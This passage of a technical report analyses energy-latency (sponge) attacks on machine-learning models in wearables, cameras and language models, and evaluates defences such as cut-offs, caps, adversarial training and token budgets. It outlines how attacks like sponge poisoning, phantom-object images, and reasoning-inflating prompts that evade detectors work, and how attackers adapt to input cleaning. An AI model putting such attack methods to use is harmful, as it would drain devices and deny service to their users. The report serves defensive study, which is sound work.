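They suggest that an attacker could deliver the mask through a compromised sensor driver, a fixed light in the camera's view or a constant sound near the cochlea. Only the driver could reproduce the mask exactly. The mask erases an event wherever it flips a one to a zero, but a light can add events and can't reliably erase them. The light would also have to flicker, because event cameras respond to changes in brightness. Each flip belongs to a particular time step, so the flicker would have to stay synchronised with the start of every recording the network processes.

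## From extra computation to a flat battery or a missed deadline

A watch that runs a model also uses energy to read sensors, light its screen and send data by radio. An attack on the model usually leaves that other energy use unchanged, so its effect on the battery depends on the share of the watch's energy that the model normally uses. Similarly, when the model is one stage of a longer process, the attack's effect on the total time depends on the share of that time the model normally takes.

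### From the model's factor to the device's

Suppose that a share $f$ of a device's energy normally goes to the part the attacker can affect, and $1 - f$ goes to everything else. An attack with amplification factor $A$ multiplies only the first share, so the whole device uses

$$fA + (1 - f) = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

times its normal energy. Gu and colleagues use the same formula for time, and it explains how SlowTrack could slow tracking 453.8-fold but the whole camera pipeline only 28.4-fold. For time, the formula assumes that the stages run one after another. A stage that runs alongside a slower one may add no delay at all.

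The new battery life is the normal battery life divided by the device's factor. The table calculates this for an imaginary device with $f = 0.1$. The factors are similar in size to those earlier in this report, but they come from very different models.

| Model's factor | An attack with a factor of about this size | Device's factor | Battery life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Crafted images for ResNet-18 | 1.003 | 0.3% |
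| 1.57 | The strongest sponge poisoning | 1.057 | 5% |
| 4 | DeepSloth on a network with early exits | 1.3 | 23% |
| 30 | Sponge examples for translation models | 3.9 | 74% |

For a deadline, let $T$ be the normal total time and $D$ the time allowed. The device is late when $T \times (1 + f(A - 1))$ exceeds $D$, which means that

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

A hypothetical pipeline normally takes $T = 20$ ms, has a deadline of $D = 33$ ms and spends a fraction $f = 0.05$ of its time in the attacked stage. That stage takes 1 ms and the pipeline has 13 ms to spare, so the stage would have to slow down more than 14-fold for the pipeline to miss its deadline. If the stage normally took half of the pipeline's time, the threshold would fall to a factor of 2.3. If the pipeline also normally took 30 ms, it would fall to 1.2.

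Wearables often have much more time to spare. Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, ran a small network for a heart-monitoring patch on a microcontroller. The network has to give one answer per second, and each takes 80 ms on the ordinary processor or 21 ms on the chip's neural accelerator. An attack would have to slow the network about 12-fold or 49-fold, respectively, before it missed that deadline.

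### How much of a wearable's energy goes into inference

Sensors often use more energy than the model. *AdaSense* (2020) puts the sensor's share of a wearable's power at up to about 47%. In *Online Human Activity Recognition using Low-Power Wearable Devices* (2018), an activity recogniser worn on the ankle used 1,695 microjoules for sensing, 310 for all computing and 43 for the radio during a typical 1.5 seconds of movement. The neural network used 32 of the 310 microjoules, or 1.6% of the combined total for sensing, computing and radio. Most of the other computing prepared the readings for the network.

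*Viveka* (Sreekumar and Chandra, 2026) describes a system that switches off sensors a wearable doesn't need for the current activity. On a smartwatch, its models used 15.2 or 47.2 microjoules per inference, depending on the dataset, and ran every two seconds, which averages 0.008 or 0.024 milliwatts. With every sensor running at full rate, the total was 5.30 or 11.27 milliwatts, so inference would account for about 0.1 or 0.2% of it. With the unneeded sensors off, the total fell to 1.34 or 4.29 milliwatts, and inference's share rose to about 0.6%. Saving energy elsewhere in a device therefore makes its battery life more sensitive to an attack that raises the model's energy use.

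These inference figures look low, since the heart patch's network needed 86 microjoules on an efficient accelerator. But even if the true figures were ten times as high, inference would account for only about 5% of the reduced total.

If the network accounts for 1.6% of the device's energy use, an attack that multiplied the network's energy by 1.57 would shorten battery life by about 0.9%. This is the best available estimate of how much the strongest published sponge poisoning attack could affect a device like the ankle-worn one, and it assumes that the chip skips zeros.

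Inference can take a much larger share of the energy on other devices. The heart patch's network draws an average of 0.086 milliwatts on the accelerator and 0.606 on the ordinary processor. Continuous radio streaming would draw 0.31 to 2.64 milliwatts, but the patch avoids this by transmitting only when the model detects a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues left sensing out of the comparison. If the patch's sensors drew the same 1.13 milliwatts as those on the ankle, inference would take about 7% of the energy with the accelerator and 35% without it. Multiplying inference energy by 1.57 would then shorten battery life by 4% with the accelerator and 17% without it. The share is highest on a device that does little besides run a model, like the phone in NMTSloth's battery test.

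### When one model decides how much work the next one does

The formula assumes that the rest of the device's workload stays the same. That assumption fails when the attacked model's output determines how much work later stages do. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of models with this weakness.

In one chain of models, an object detector monitoring traffic sends every person it finds to a recognition model and every car to a licence-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 332 billion operations and recognising a person about 10 billion, so a falsely detected car wastes some 32 times as much computation as a falsely detected person. An attack designed only to produce many boxes is not designed to favour cars.

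AESOP first estimates how much an attack could multiply the work on each route through the chain and picks the route with the highest total. It then changes each pixel by up to 4% to create objects that take this route, giving more weight to the models that can add the most work.

On a chain for monitoring expressways, this multiplied the number of operations by 2,407. With the same limit on pixel changes, the best of three attacks aimed at the detector alone multiplied it by 117. A chain for wildlife cameras sends only animals labelled as elephants to a second classifier, which takes a lot of computation. AESOP multiplied the work there by 2,028, while Phantom Sponges slightly reduced it, presumably because its phantom objects were not elephants.

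There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these factors. Li and colleagues built the five main chains from models with untrained weights and ran them on a desktop GPU. When they tested transfer to detectors whose parameters the attacker didn't know, the factor for operations fell to between 3.6 and 58, and two of the chains took 15 to 25% less time than usual in some of these tests.

Operation counts also don't show which attack causes the most delay. On the traffic chain, phantom cars multiplied operations by 983 and time by 87. Phantom people multiplied operations by only 336 but time by 305, because each of the many small recognition jobs has a fixed overhead. An attacker trying to drain a battery might therefore choose a different attack from one trying to delay the system.

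On a smart-home pipeline that ends in a large language model, an attack increased the number of operations 870-fold but the running time only from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. The language model takes most of the time, and its input is a short summary no matter how many objects the detector reports. The operation count also seems to leave out the language model. The count for the whole pipeline on an ordinary image is 3.25 billion, but a model with 70 billion parameters, the size Li and colleagues list, needs roughly 140 billion operations for a single token. Including the language model would make the 870-fold increase far smaller.

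#### Wearables that turn on sensors or the radio

A wearable with one small model can have the same weakness if the model's answer controls other hardware. Sreekumar and Chandra's system turns on more sensors when its model is unsure of the activity. In one configuration, it returns to a default setting when no activity reaches a probability of 10%. A model that gave each of 12 activities the same probability, about 8%, would trigger this. If the default means every sensor at full rate, power would rise from 1.34 to 5.30 milliwatts, a factor of 4, even though the model did no extra computation. (The 1.34 comes from a best-case configuration. Stricter tests found a smaller saving, which would put the factor at about 2.8.)

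False alarms are the main threat to the heart patch's battery. Each alarm uploads about 30 seconds of data, which uses around 2.64 millijoules, 31 times as much as an inference on the accelerator. With no alarms, computing and radio use 7.4 joules a day. Readings that triggered an upload every second would raise this to about 236 joules. Software that merges repeated alarms would prevent much of the increase.

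Neither study tested crafted readings, so these are upper estimates. But they are far larger than anything an attacker could achieve by removing zeros from the same models. For such a device, ordinary adversarial examples that cause low-confidence or wrong labels may threaten the battery more than inputs designed to increase computation.

### What else changes the outcome

#### Existing limits

Every mechanism can slow a stage only up to some limit. Comparing that limit with the slowdown needed to miss the deadline can show whether a miss is possible, without running an attack. If a stage would have to take 14 times as long to miss the deadline, but its longest path takes only twice the usual time, no input can make the device late.

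Software limits can also turn delay into lost data. Li and colleagues built a version of the traffic chain from trained models and fed it ten attacked images. These caused 9,315 licence-plate readings instead of the usual 6, and throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Batching the work and limiting the queues between models restored throughput to 0.354 images per second, but the software discarded 96.7% of the plate-reading requests. With ordinary images and limited queues, it discarded none. A full queue discards requests for real and phantom cars alike, so some real cars would probably go unrecorded, although Li and colleagues counted discarded requests rather than missed cars.

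#### Queues

Without such a limit, late work can pile up. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33 ms and each attacked frame takes 43 ms to process. The first is 10 ms late, but after 100 frames the system is a second behind. If ordinary frames take 20 ms, it then needs another 77 frames, or about 2.5 seconds, to catch up after the attack stops. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the backlog and the recovery time because neither can be determined from the delay to one frame.

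#### Shared hardware

On a small device, the processor that runs the model may also have to collect sensor readings and manage the radio, so a long inference can delay those tasks too. When several users share a server, delays can also grow disproportionately to the extra computation, as they did in the GateDrain simulation.

#### Fallback behaviour

The same delay can cause a crash in one car and an unnecessary stop in another. Shumailov and colleagues point to draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. An attack would make such a car unavailable, which is still a problem but less dangerous than a crash.

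The solar-powered person detector that Jahanbazi and colleagues built also monitors the energy in its capacitor and adjusts its work to match, so an attack would probably make it process fewer pictures rather than shut it down suddenly.

#### How often the attacker can deliver an input

If the attacker controls only a share $p$ of the inputs, the device's factor for energy becomes

$$1 + pf(A - 1)$$

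With $f = 0.1$ and $A = 30$, attacking every input shortens battery life by 74%, but attacking one in a hundred shortens it by less than 3%. Sponge poisoning affects every input, so a poisoned model that uses 1.57 times the normal energy per inference wastes about as much energy as crafted inputs that use 30 times the normal energy but make up 2% of the total.

Attacked inputs can still matter when they are rare, if each one multiplies processing time by a very large factor. In the traffic chain with trained models, 100 ordinary images took 151 seconds to process. With one attacked image among the 100, the total was 314 seconds, and with ten it was 2,726 seconds.

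### Measuring the energy of a short inference

An amplification factor is only as reliable as the measurement for the ordinary input, which is often harder to measure because processing it takes so little time. *AESOP*, for example, reports that an attack on the wildlife chain raised the energy per image from 0.04 to 1,720 joules, a factor of 43,000, and the time from 0.021 to 8.8 seconds. Dividing energy by time gives an average power of about 2 watts for ordinary images and 195 watts for attacked ones. A powerful desktop GPU draws more than 2 watts even when idle, so the energy figure for ordinary images is almost certainly too low and the factor too high.

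Researchers measure energy in several ways, each with its own problems:

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss on a short inference |
|---|---|---|
| Processor counters, such as Intel's RAPL | Energy used by the processor | Readings become unreliable if software samples the counters too quickly. They leave out sensors and the radio. |
| GPU counters, through Nvidia's NVML | Power drawn by the graphics card | Readings can be unstable at high sampling rates or when the load alternates between high and low. |
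| Software estimates, such as CodeCarbon | Energy estimated while a program runs | Very small amounts can fall below the tool's precision. |
| Simulators | Operations and memory accesses, multiplied by a fixed energy for each | They can detect tiny differences but may leave out idle power, heat and changes in clock speed. |
| External meters | Current through a supply line | A slow meter can blur the inference together with whatever else uses the same supply. |

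The choice of how to measure energy matters much more for small effects than for large ones. For one set of sponge examples against a translation model, Shumailov and colleagues found that energy use rose by a factor of 34 when measured with processor counters, 41 with GPU counters and 36 with their simulator. For MobileNet-V2, the increase was 1.5% on a CPU but over 7% in the simulator.

Researchers can measure the energy of a short inference by running the model many times and dividing the total energy by the number of runs. Sreekumar and Chandra ran theirs 10,000 times in a row on the watch and used Android's power profiler. This helps when a single run uses too little energy to register, as in the near-zero readings that Hasan and colleagues got from CodeCarbon. But a processor that runs continuously stays awake and warm, while a watch that classifies movement every two seconds may have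 to wake up for each inference. Repeated runs spread that wake-up energy over thousands of results, so it adds almost nothing to the average.

External meters can measure the device in normal use. *Toward Ultra-Low-Power Remote Health Monitoring* (2023) used a current sensor on the battery of an activity monitor, which captured sensing, processing and transmission together. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the line that supplies the processor and the accelerator, and subtracted the power these drew while awake but idle. This isolates the inference better but leaves out the rest of the device. The two approaches can be used together as long as $f$ and $A$ count the same energy. If the factor leaves out idle power and the share includes it, the factor is too high to combine with that share.

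Even careful measurements vary. For the heart patch's network, the standard deviation between runs was under 1% of the energy on the ordinary processor but about 8% on the accelerator. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each kind of input:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, $d$ is the difference to detect, and $n$ is the number of runs that gives about an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 3% increase on the accelerator would take about 120 runs of each kind, which is close to the 100 to 300 measurements that Shumailov and colleagues needed to tell crafted images from ordinary ones on a CPU.

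Repeating measurements doesn't remove differences between machines. Shumailov and colleagues found variation of up to tenfold between two similar servers, and they warn that results depend on the hardware and "even weather outside". Measuring ordinary inputs on one machine and attacked inputs on another could therefore show a tenfold difference even if the attack had no effect.

### What a convincing test on a small device would report

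Gu and colleagues recommend that studies report a count of the work done as well as the time taken, together with the quantities that connect a model's factor to the whole system. For an activity recogniser on a watch or microcontroller, a convincing test would report the following:

- **The work inside the model.** Researchers should count non-zero activations, or the layers run in a network with early exits, on the exact version installed on the device. Converting a model to 8-bit numbers can change the count.
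- **Time and energy per inference.** An external meter should record both on the device itself, with ordinary and attacked inputs in random order after the temperature has settled. The report should give the number of runs, their spread and the absolute values.
- **Energy for the whole device.** Sensors and radio should run as they would in normal use. This gives $f$, and it also reveals whether the model's answers turn on other hardware.
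- **A fair comparison.** Crafted readings need to be compared with typical recordings, with the most demanding ordinary activity and with random noise of the same size. A poisoned model needs a clean one with the same design and training data, and several training runs of each.
- **The ceiling.** Running every optional layer and filling the network with non-zero values shows the most that any input could achieve.
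- **The deadline and what happens after it.** The useful figures are the normal time, the time allowed, the share of late or discarded windows, and how long the device takes to recover.
- **The attacker's position.** This includes what the attacker knows about the model, what share of the readings they control, and whether the changes passed through a real sensor or went directly into the data.
- **Accuracy.** A drop in accuracy could expose the attack before the battery runs down.

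## Defences, and which of them suit small devices

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence when they introduced sponge examples. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy it uses on ordinary inputs and sets a cut-off above the usual range. If processing an input reaches the cut-off, the software stops the computation and returns an error.

### A cut-off saves energy but gives no answer

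A cut-off at twice the ordinary average limits the amplification factor to about 2, however good the attack is. On the 2016 English–German translator, where sponge examples used about 28 times the usual energy, this would save over 90% of an attacked input's energy use. The cut-off requires no access to the model's parameters, but people whose legitimate inputs are unusually demanding also get an error.

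An energy cut-off is much less useful when the attack's effect is small. Crafted images raised ResNet-18's energy use by only about 3%, and energy use also varies among ordinary photographs, so a cut-off low enough to stop the crafted images would reject some photographs as well. A cut-off also does little against sponge poisoning if the operator sets it by measuring the poisoned model, because the baseline then includes the extra energy.

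An occasional missing answer may be acceptable on a battery-powered device, but less so in a car's camera system. If the system normally takes 20 ms per frame and stops processing each frame at 33 ms, no backlog builds up, but the car gets no detections from any attacked frame. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend designing real-time systems for their worst case and adding a fallback.

Another defence is to make every input take the same time. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, explored this for non-maximum suppression (NMS), mainly because its running time reveals how confident a detector is. An attacker can't slow down a step that always takes its maximum time, but ordinary inputs then take that long too, so this defence is poorly suited to battery-powered devices.

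### Limiting what enters a stage or what leaves it

An admission cap reduces a stage's work by limiting what enters it, while an emission cap only limits what leaves. If 20,000 candidate boxes reach NMS, an admission cap of 1,000 reduces the comparisons from about 200 million to 499,500.

An emission cap of 10 saves none of these comparisons in the usual YOLO software, because the software applies the cap after NMS has finished. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that NMS could instead stop once it has kept ten boxes. It would then need at most about 200,000 comparisons, plus the initial sorting.

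A limit on output tokens caps both a language model's output and the work of generating it. It doesn't reduce the work of reading the prompt, which needs its own cap.

Choosing an admission cap is difficult when the normal number of items varies. In the TrackFlood experiments, Gu and colleagues placed one between the detector and the tracker. It kept the detections with the highest confidence, and sorting them took a negligible amount of time. These are the results on a Jetson AGX Orin:

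| Detector | Cap (detections per frame) | Ordinary detections admitted | Total time under attack, as a multiple of the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | none | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26-n | none | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

Discarding 58% of ordinary detections to avoid an 8% delay makes little sense. The caps would be more worthwhile against a stronger attack, but an attacker who knows about them could give phantom objects higher confidence than real ones. Even with the caps, tracks can accumulate from frame to frame.

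### TrackShield: a tracker that stays on time

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the caps inside the tracker, where tracks accumulate. ByteTrack matches tracks with detections in three stages. TrackShield limits both numbers at each stage to roughly the 99th percentile for ordinary video. In the main test, this allowed at most

$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

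pairs per frame. TrackShield also watches for unusual growth in the number of tracks. If it detects any, it limits new tracks, and if the growth continues, it deletes tracks that look like phantoms.

Under the SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, TrackShield cut the average tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds. The caps alone reduced it to 12.6 milliseconds. The share of frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds fell from 100% to 0.7%.

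On ordinary video, TrackShield takes about 1 millisecond per frame and lowers a standard tracking score from 57.6 to 56.5. A more sensitive setting lowers the score to 17.4, because the defence then deletes almost every new track. TrackShield doesn't require retraining or access to the detector's parameters, but the developer has to modify the tracker and calibrate the limits on ordinary video.

The caps do not limit work done outside the matching stages. Before matching, some trackers run a network that describes each object's appearance so that they can recognise it later. With one such tracker, TrackShield reduced the time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. The appearance network took 10.85 of the remaining 10.94 seconds, because it processed every phantom detection before the caps applied.

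The defended tracker runs on time but misses almost every real object. In a separate accuracy test under attack, it missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without the defence. Phantoms probably took most of the places under the caps, and the defence also deleted new tracks, whether real or not. On another video, the attack slowed the undefended pipeline by only 6%, but TrackShield still cut the average number of tracks to 4, compared with about 41 in ordinary video. An attacker might therefore be able to use the defence to disrupt the tracker. Gu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade TrackShield.

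### Training a detector to ignore phantoms

Adversarial training reduces the number of phantom objects that a detector produces. The training algorithm repeatedly alters images to create phantoms, then adjusts the detector's parameters so that it still gives the right answer. *Underload*, the version in *Can't Slow me Down*, concentrates on the background, where phantoms are easiest to create.

It also estimates how many boxes the hardware can handle:

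$$\alpha\frac{C^2}{S} + \beta\frac{C}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of boxes entering NMS, $S$ is how fast the GPU compares boxes, and $B$ is how fast data moves between the GPU and the CPU. $T$ is the time allowed, $T_{\text{network}}$ is the time the network takes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling factors. The Jetson NX measurements in *Overload* imply that the device takes about 0.7 nanoseconds to compare each pair of boxes. Ignoring data transfer, it could handle about 7,000 boxes if 17 milliseconds were left for NMS.

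On a Jetson Orin NX, the training raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The training adds no work when the detector runs, but the developer needs the detector's parameters, labelled images and considerable computing power; Wang and colleagues used a workstation with eight RTX 4090 GPUs.

The defence lowers accuracy for ordinary users even when there is no attack. On a scale of 0 to 100, YOLOv5s's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on one collection of everyday photographs and from 51.3 to 43.6 on another. On driving scenes, it fell from 50.7 to 34.6, a loss of almost a third.

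The training lowered the accuracy of YOLOv8s, a newer detector, by 14 points on driving scenes. That is a large loss given how little the attack slows this detector. With one software format on the Orin NX, the attack raised its processing time only from 30.1 to 33.2 milliseconds.

The same approach has worked for text classifiers with early exits. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a model that normally stopped at around the sixth layer but ran to an average of 11.5 layers under an attack called SlowBERT. Further training on sentences with swapped or replaced words brought the average back to between 6.1 and 6.4, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

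### Cleaning the input, and attackers who adapt

Since many attacks depend on small, precise changes to the input, compressing or blurring it may remove them. According to the survey, a method called DefQ used modified JPEG compression to counter DeepSloth, after which over 85% of inputs stopped early again. Resizing images cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked YOLOv5 detector. In EVADE's tests, compression and other cleaning also removed most phantom boxes. None of these tests involved attackers who took the cleaning into account.

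In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues tested image cleaning as a defence for a system where a small model sends uncertain images to the cloud. They tried 12 settings, including JPEG compression, added noise, a median filter and random resizing. Against an attacker who ignored the cleaning, the best setting reduced the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9% to 85.6%. When the attacker adapted to the cleaning, the share was at least 99.8% with every setting.

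The attacker adapted easily to input cleaning. When the cleaning was random, the attacker averaged the calculation of the pixel changes over several random versions. Rounding and compression give the optimiser no useful slope, so the attacker ran the real cleaning step but calculated the pixel changes as if it had left the image unchanged.

Even without an attack, the stronger cleaning settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the share of ordinary images sent to the cloud, initially 46.3%, by up to 7.5 points, which could add about 16% to the cloud's normal workload.

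### Monitoring activation density

A device could also count non-zero activations and raise an alarm when there are unusually many. The survey describes this as a lightweight way to detect sponge examples, but results from Müller and Quiring suggest it would often be unreliable. On ResNet-18, the 100 densest ordinary photographs were slightly denser on average than images crafted by gradient search. Even if only those 100 out of 50,000 photographs triggered the alarm, a camera that classified one picture per second would raise about 170 false alarms a day. On DenseNet-121, the crafted images were denser on average than the densest photographs, so an alarm could work better there.

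The monitoring software needs access to the values inside the network, and counting them adds computation. In the first layer of the activity recogniser described earlier, each activation takes 30 multiplications, so one extra operation per activation adds about 3%, which is as much as many crafted images add. The overhead would be smaller in layers with more multiplications per activation or on a chip that counts zeros in hardware. Monitoring makes more sense for spiking networks, where crafted recordings multiplied the operations by up to 2.6.

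### Token budgets and requests for brevity

An enforced token budget caps a large language model's output, while a prompt asking for brevity only makes a shorter answer more likely. The survey reports that asking models to reason concisely shortened their answers by about 48%. A related method puts an estimated token budget into the prompt. But the model can exceed the requested length, and an attacker who controls the prompt can remove or contradict the request.

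Training can also shorten answers. CoT-Valve reduced the average reasoning on school arithmetic problems from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. It adjusts the model's parameters, so it requires access to them, and it doesn't guarantee a maximum length either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that most such methods aim to save computation on ordinary requests, and only a smaller group explicitly defends against attacks.

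If a request for brevity shortens ordinary answers but an attack overrides it, the amplification factor rises even though the service does less work overall.

Detecting malicious prompts has worked badly so far. ReasoningBomb's puzzles got past three kinds of detector at least 98.4% of the time. *BenchOverflow* (2026) studies plain requests that seem harmless but also produce excessive text. An enforced budget limits the output whatever the request's purpose.

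Limiting output length hurts people who ask hard questions. A limit of 4,096 tokens would cut the average answer to a ReasoningBomb prompt by about three quarters, but the same models used almost 12,000 tokens on an average competition problem. A translation app can set a low limit more safely, because the length of the source text is a good guide to the length of the translation.

### What a watch or sensor could run

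No published study appears to have tested these defences against an energy-latency attack on a microcontroller or wearable, so the last column of the table is inferred from what each defence requires.

| Defence | What it needs | Could a microcontroller or wearable use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time cut-off | A timer and measurements of ordinary inputs | Yes, but a model that always does the same work would rarely reach it |
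| Energy cut-off | A way to measure energy during inference | Only with suitable hardware |
| Admission cap | A counter, and sometimes a sort | Yes, if the device has something to limit, such as uploads |
| TrackShield | A tracker the developer can modify | Its limits and history need only a few kilobytes, but the camera detector and tracker would need a larger computer |
| Adversarial training | Parameters, data and extra training | Yes, because the training happens elsewhere, but the loss of accuracy is unknown for sensor models |
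| Input cleaning | A filter that runs on every input | Simple filters would fit, but offer weak protection |
| Density monitoring | Access to values inside the network | Yes, though it may use about as much energy as it saves |
| Token limit | One counter | Yes, on a watch or phone that generates text |
| Request for brevity | A few extra prompt tokens | On a phone, but without a guaranteed limit |

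Pruning would also fit, with the drawbacks described earlier.

For a wearable that can call on a larger model or a radio, the most promising option is probably a cap with a cheaper answer to fall back on. In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues gave each user an allowance of cloud requests that refills at a steady rate. If the allowance holds at most $b$ requests and refills at a rate $r$, the number accepted over a period $W$ is

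$$N \le b + rW$$

When the system refuses a request, the user gets the small model's answer, which the device has already computed.

The heart patch described earlier could limit its uploads in the same way. With an allowance of five uploads that refills at four per hour, false alarms could trigger at most 101 uploads a day, using about 0.27 joules, compared with 228 joules for an upload every second. However, false alarms could use up the allowance just before a real emergency. The patch would need a way to let urgent alarms through, and an attacker might learn to imitate those.

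Such limits can also affect legitimate users. Attackers can get around individual limits by creating many accounts, so the GateDrain study also tested a shared limit for all users who hadn't logged in. In a simulated attack, the combined limits reduced the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But they also blocked 52.1% of cloud requests from legitimate users who hadn't logged in, and the estimated accuracy for all legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

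A sensor with early exits could apply the same idea without a cloud connection. Once it had used its energy budget for the hour, it could accept the first exit's answer, however uncertain. This would protect the battery and still give an answer on time, but the answer might be wrong if an attacker had altered the readings. In the GateDrain study, most of the small model's answers to attacked images were wrong.
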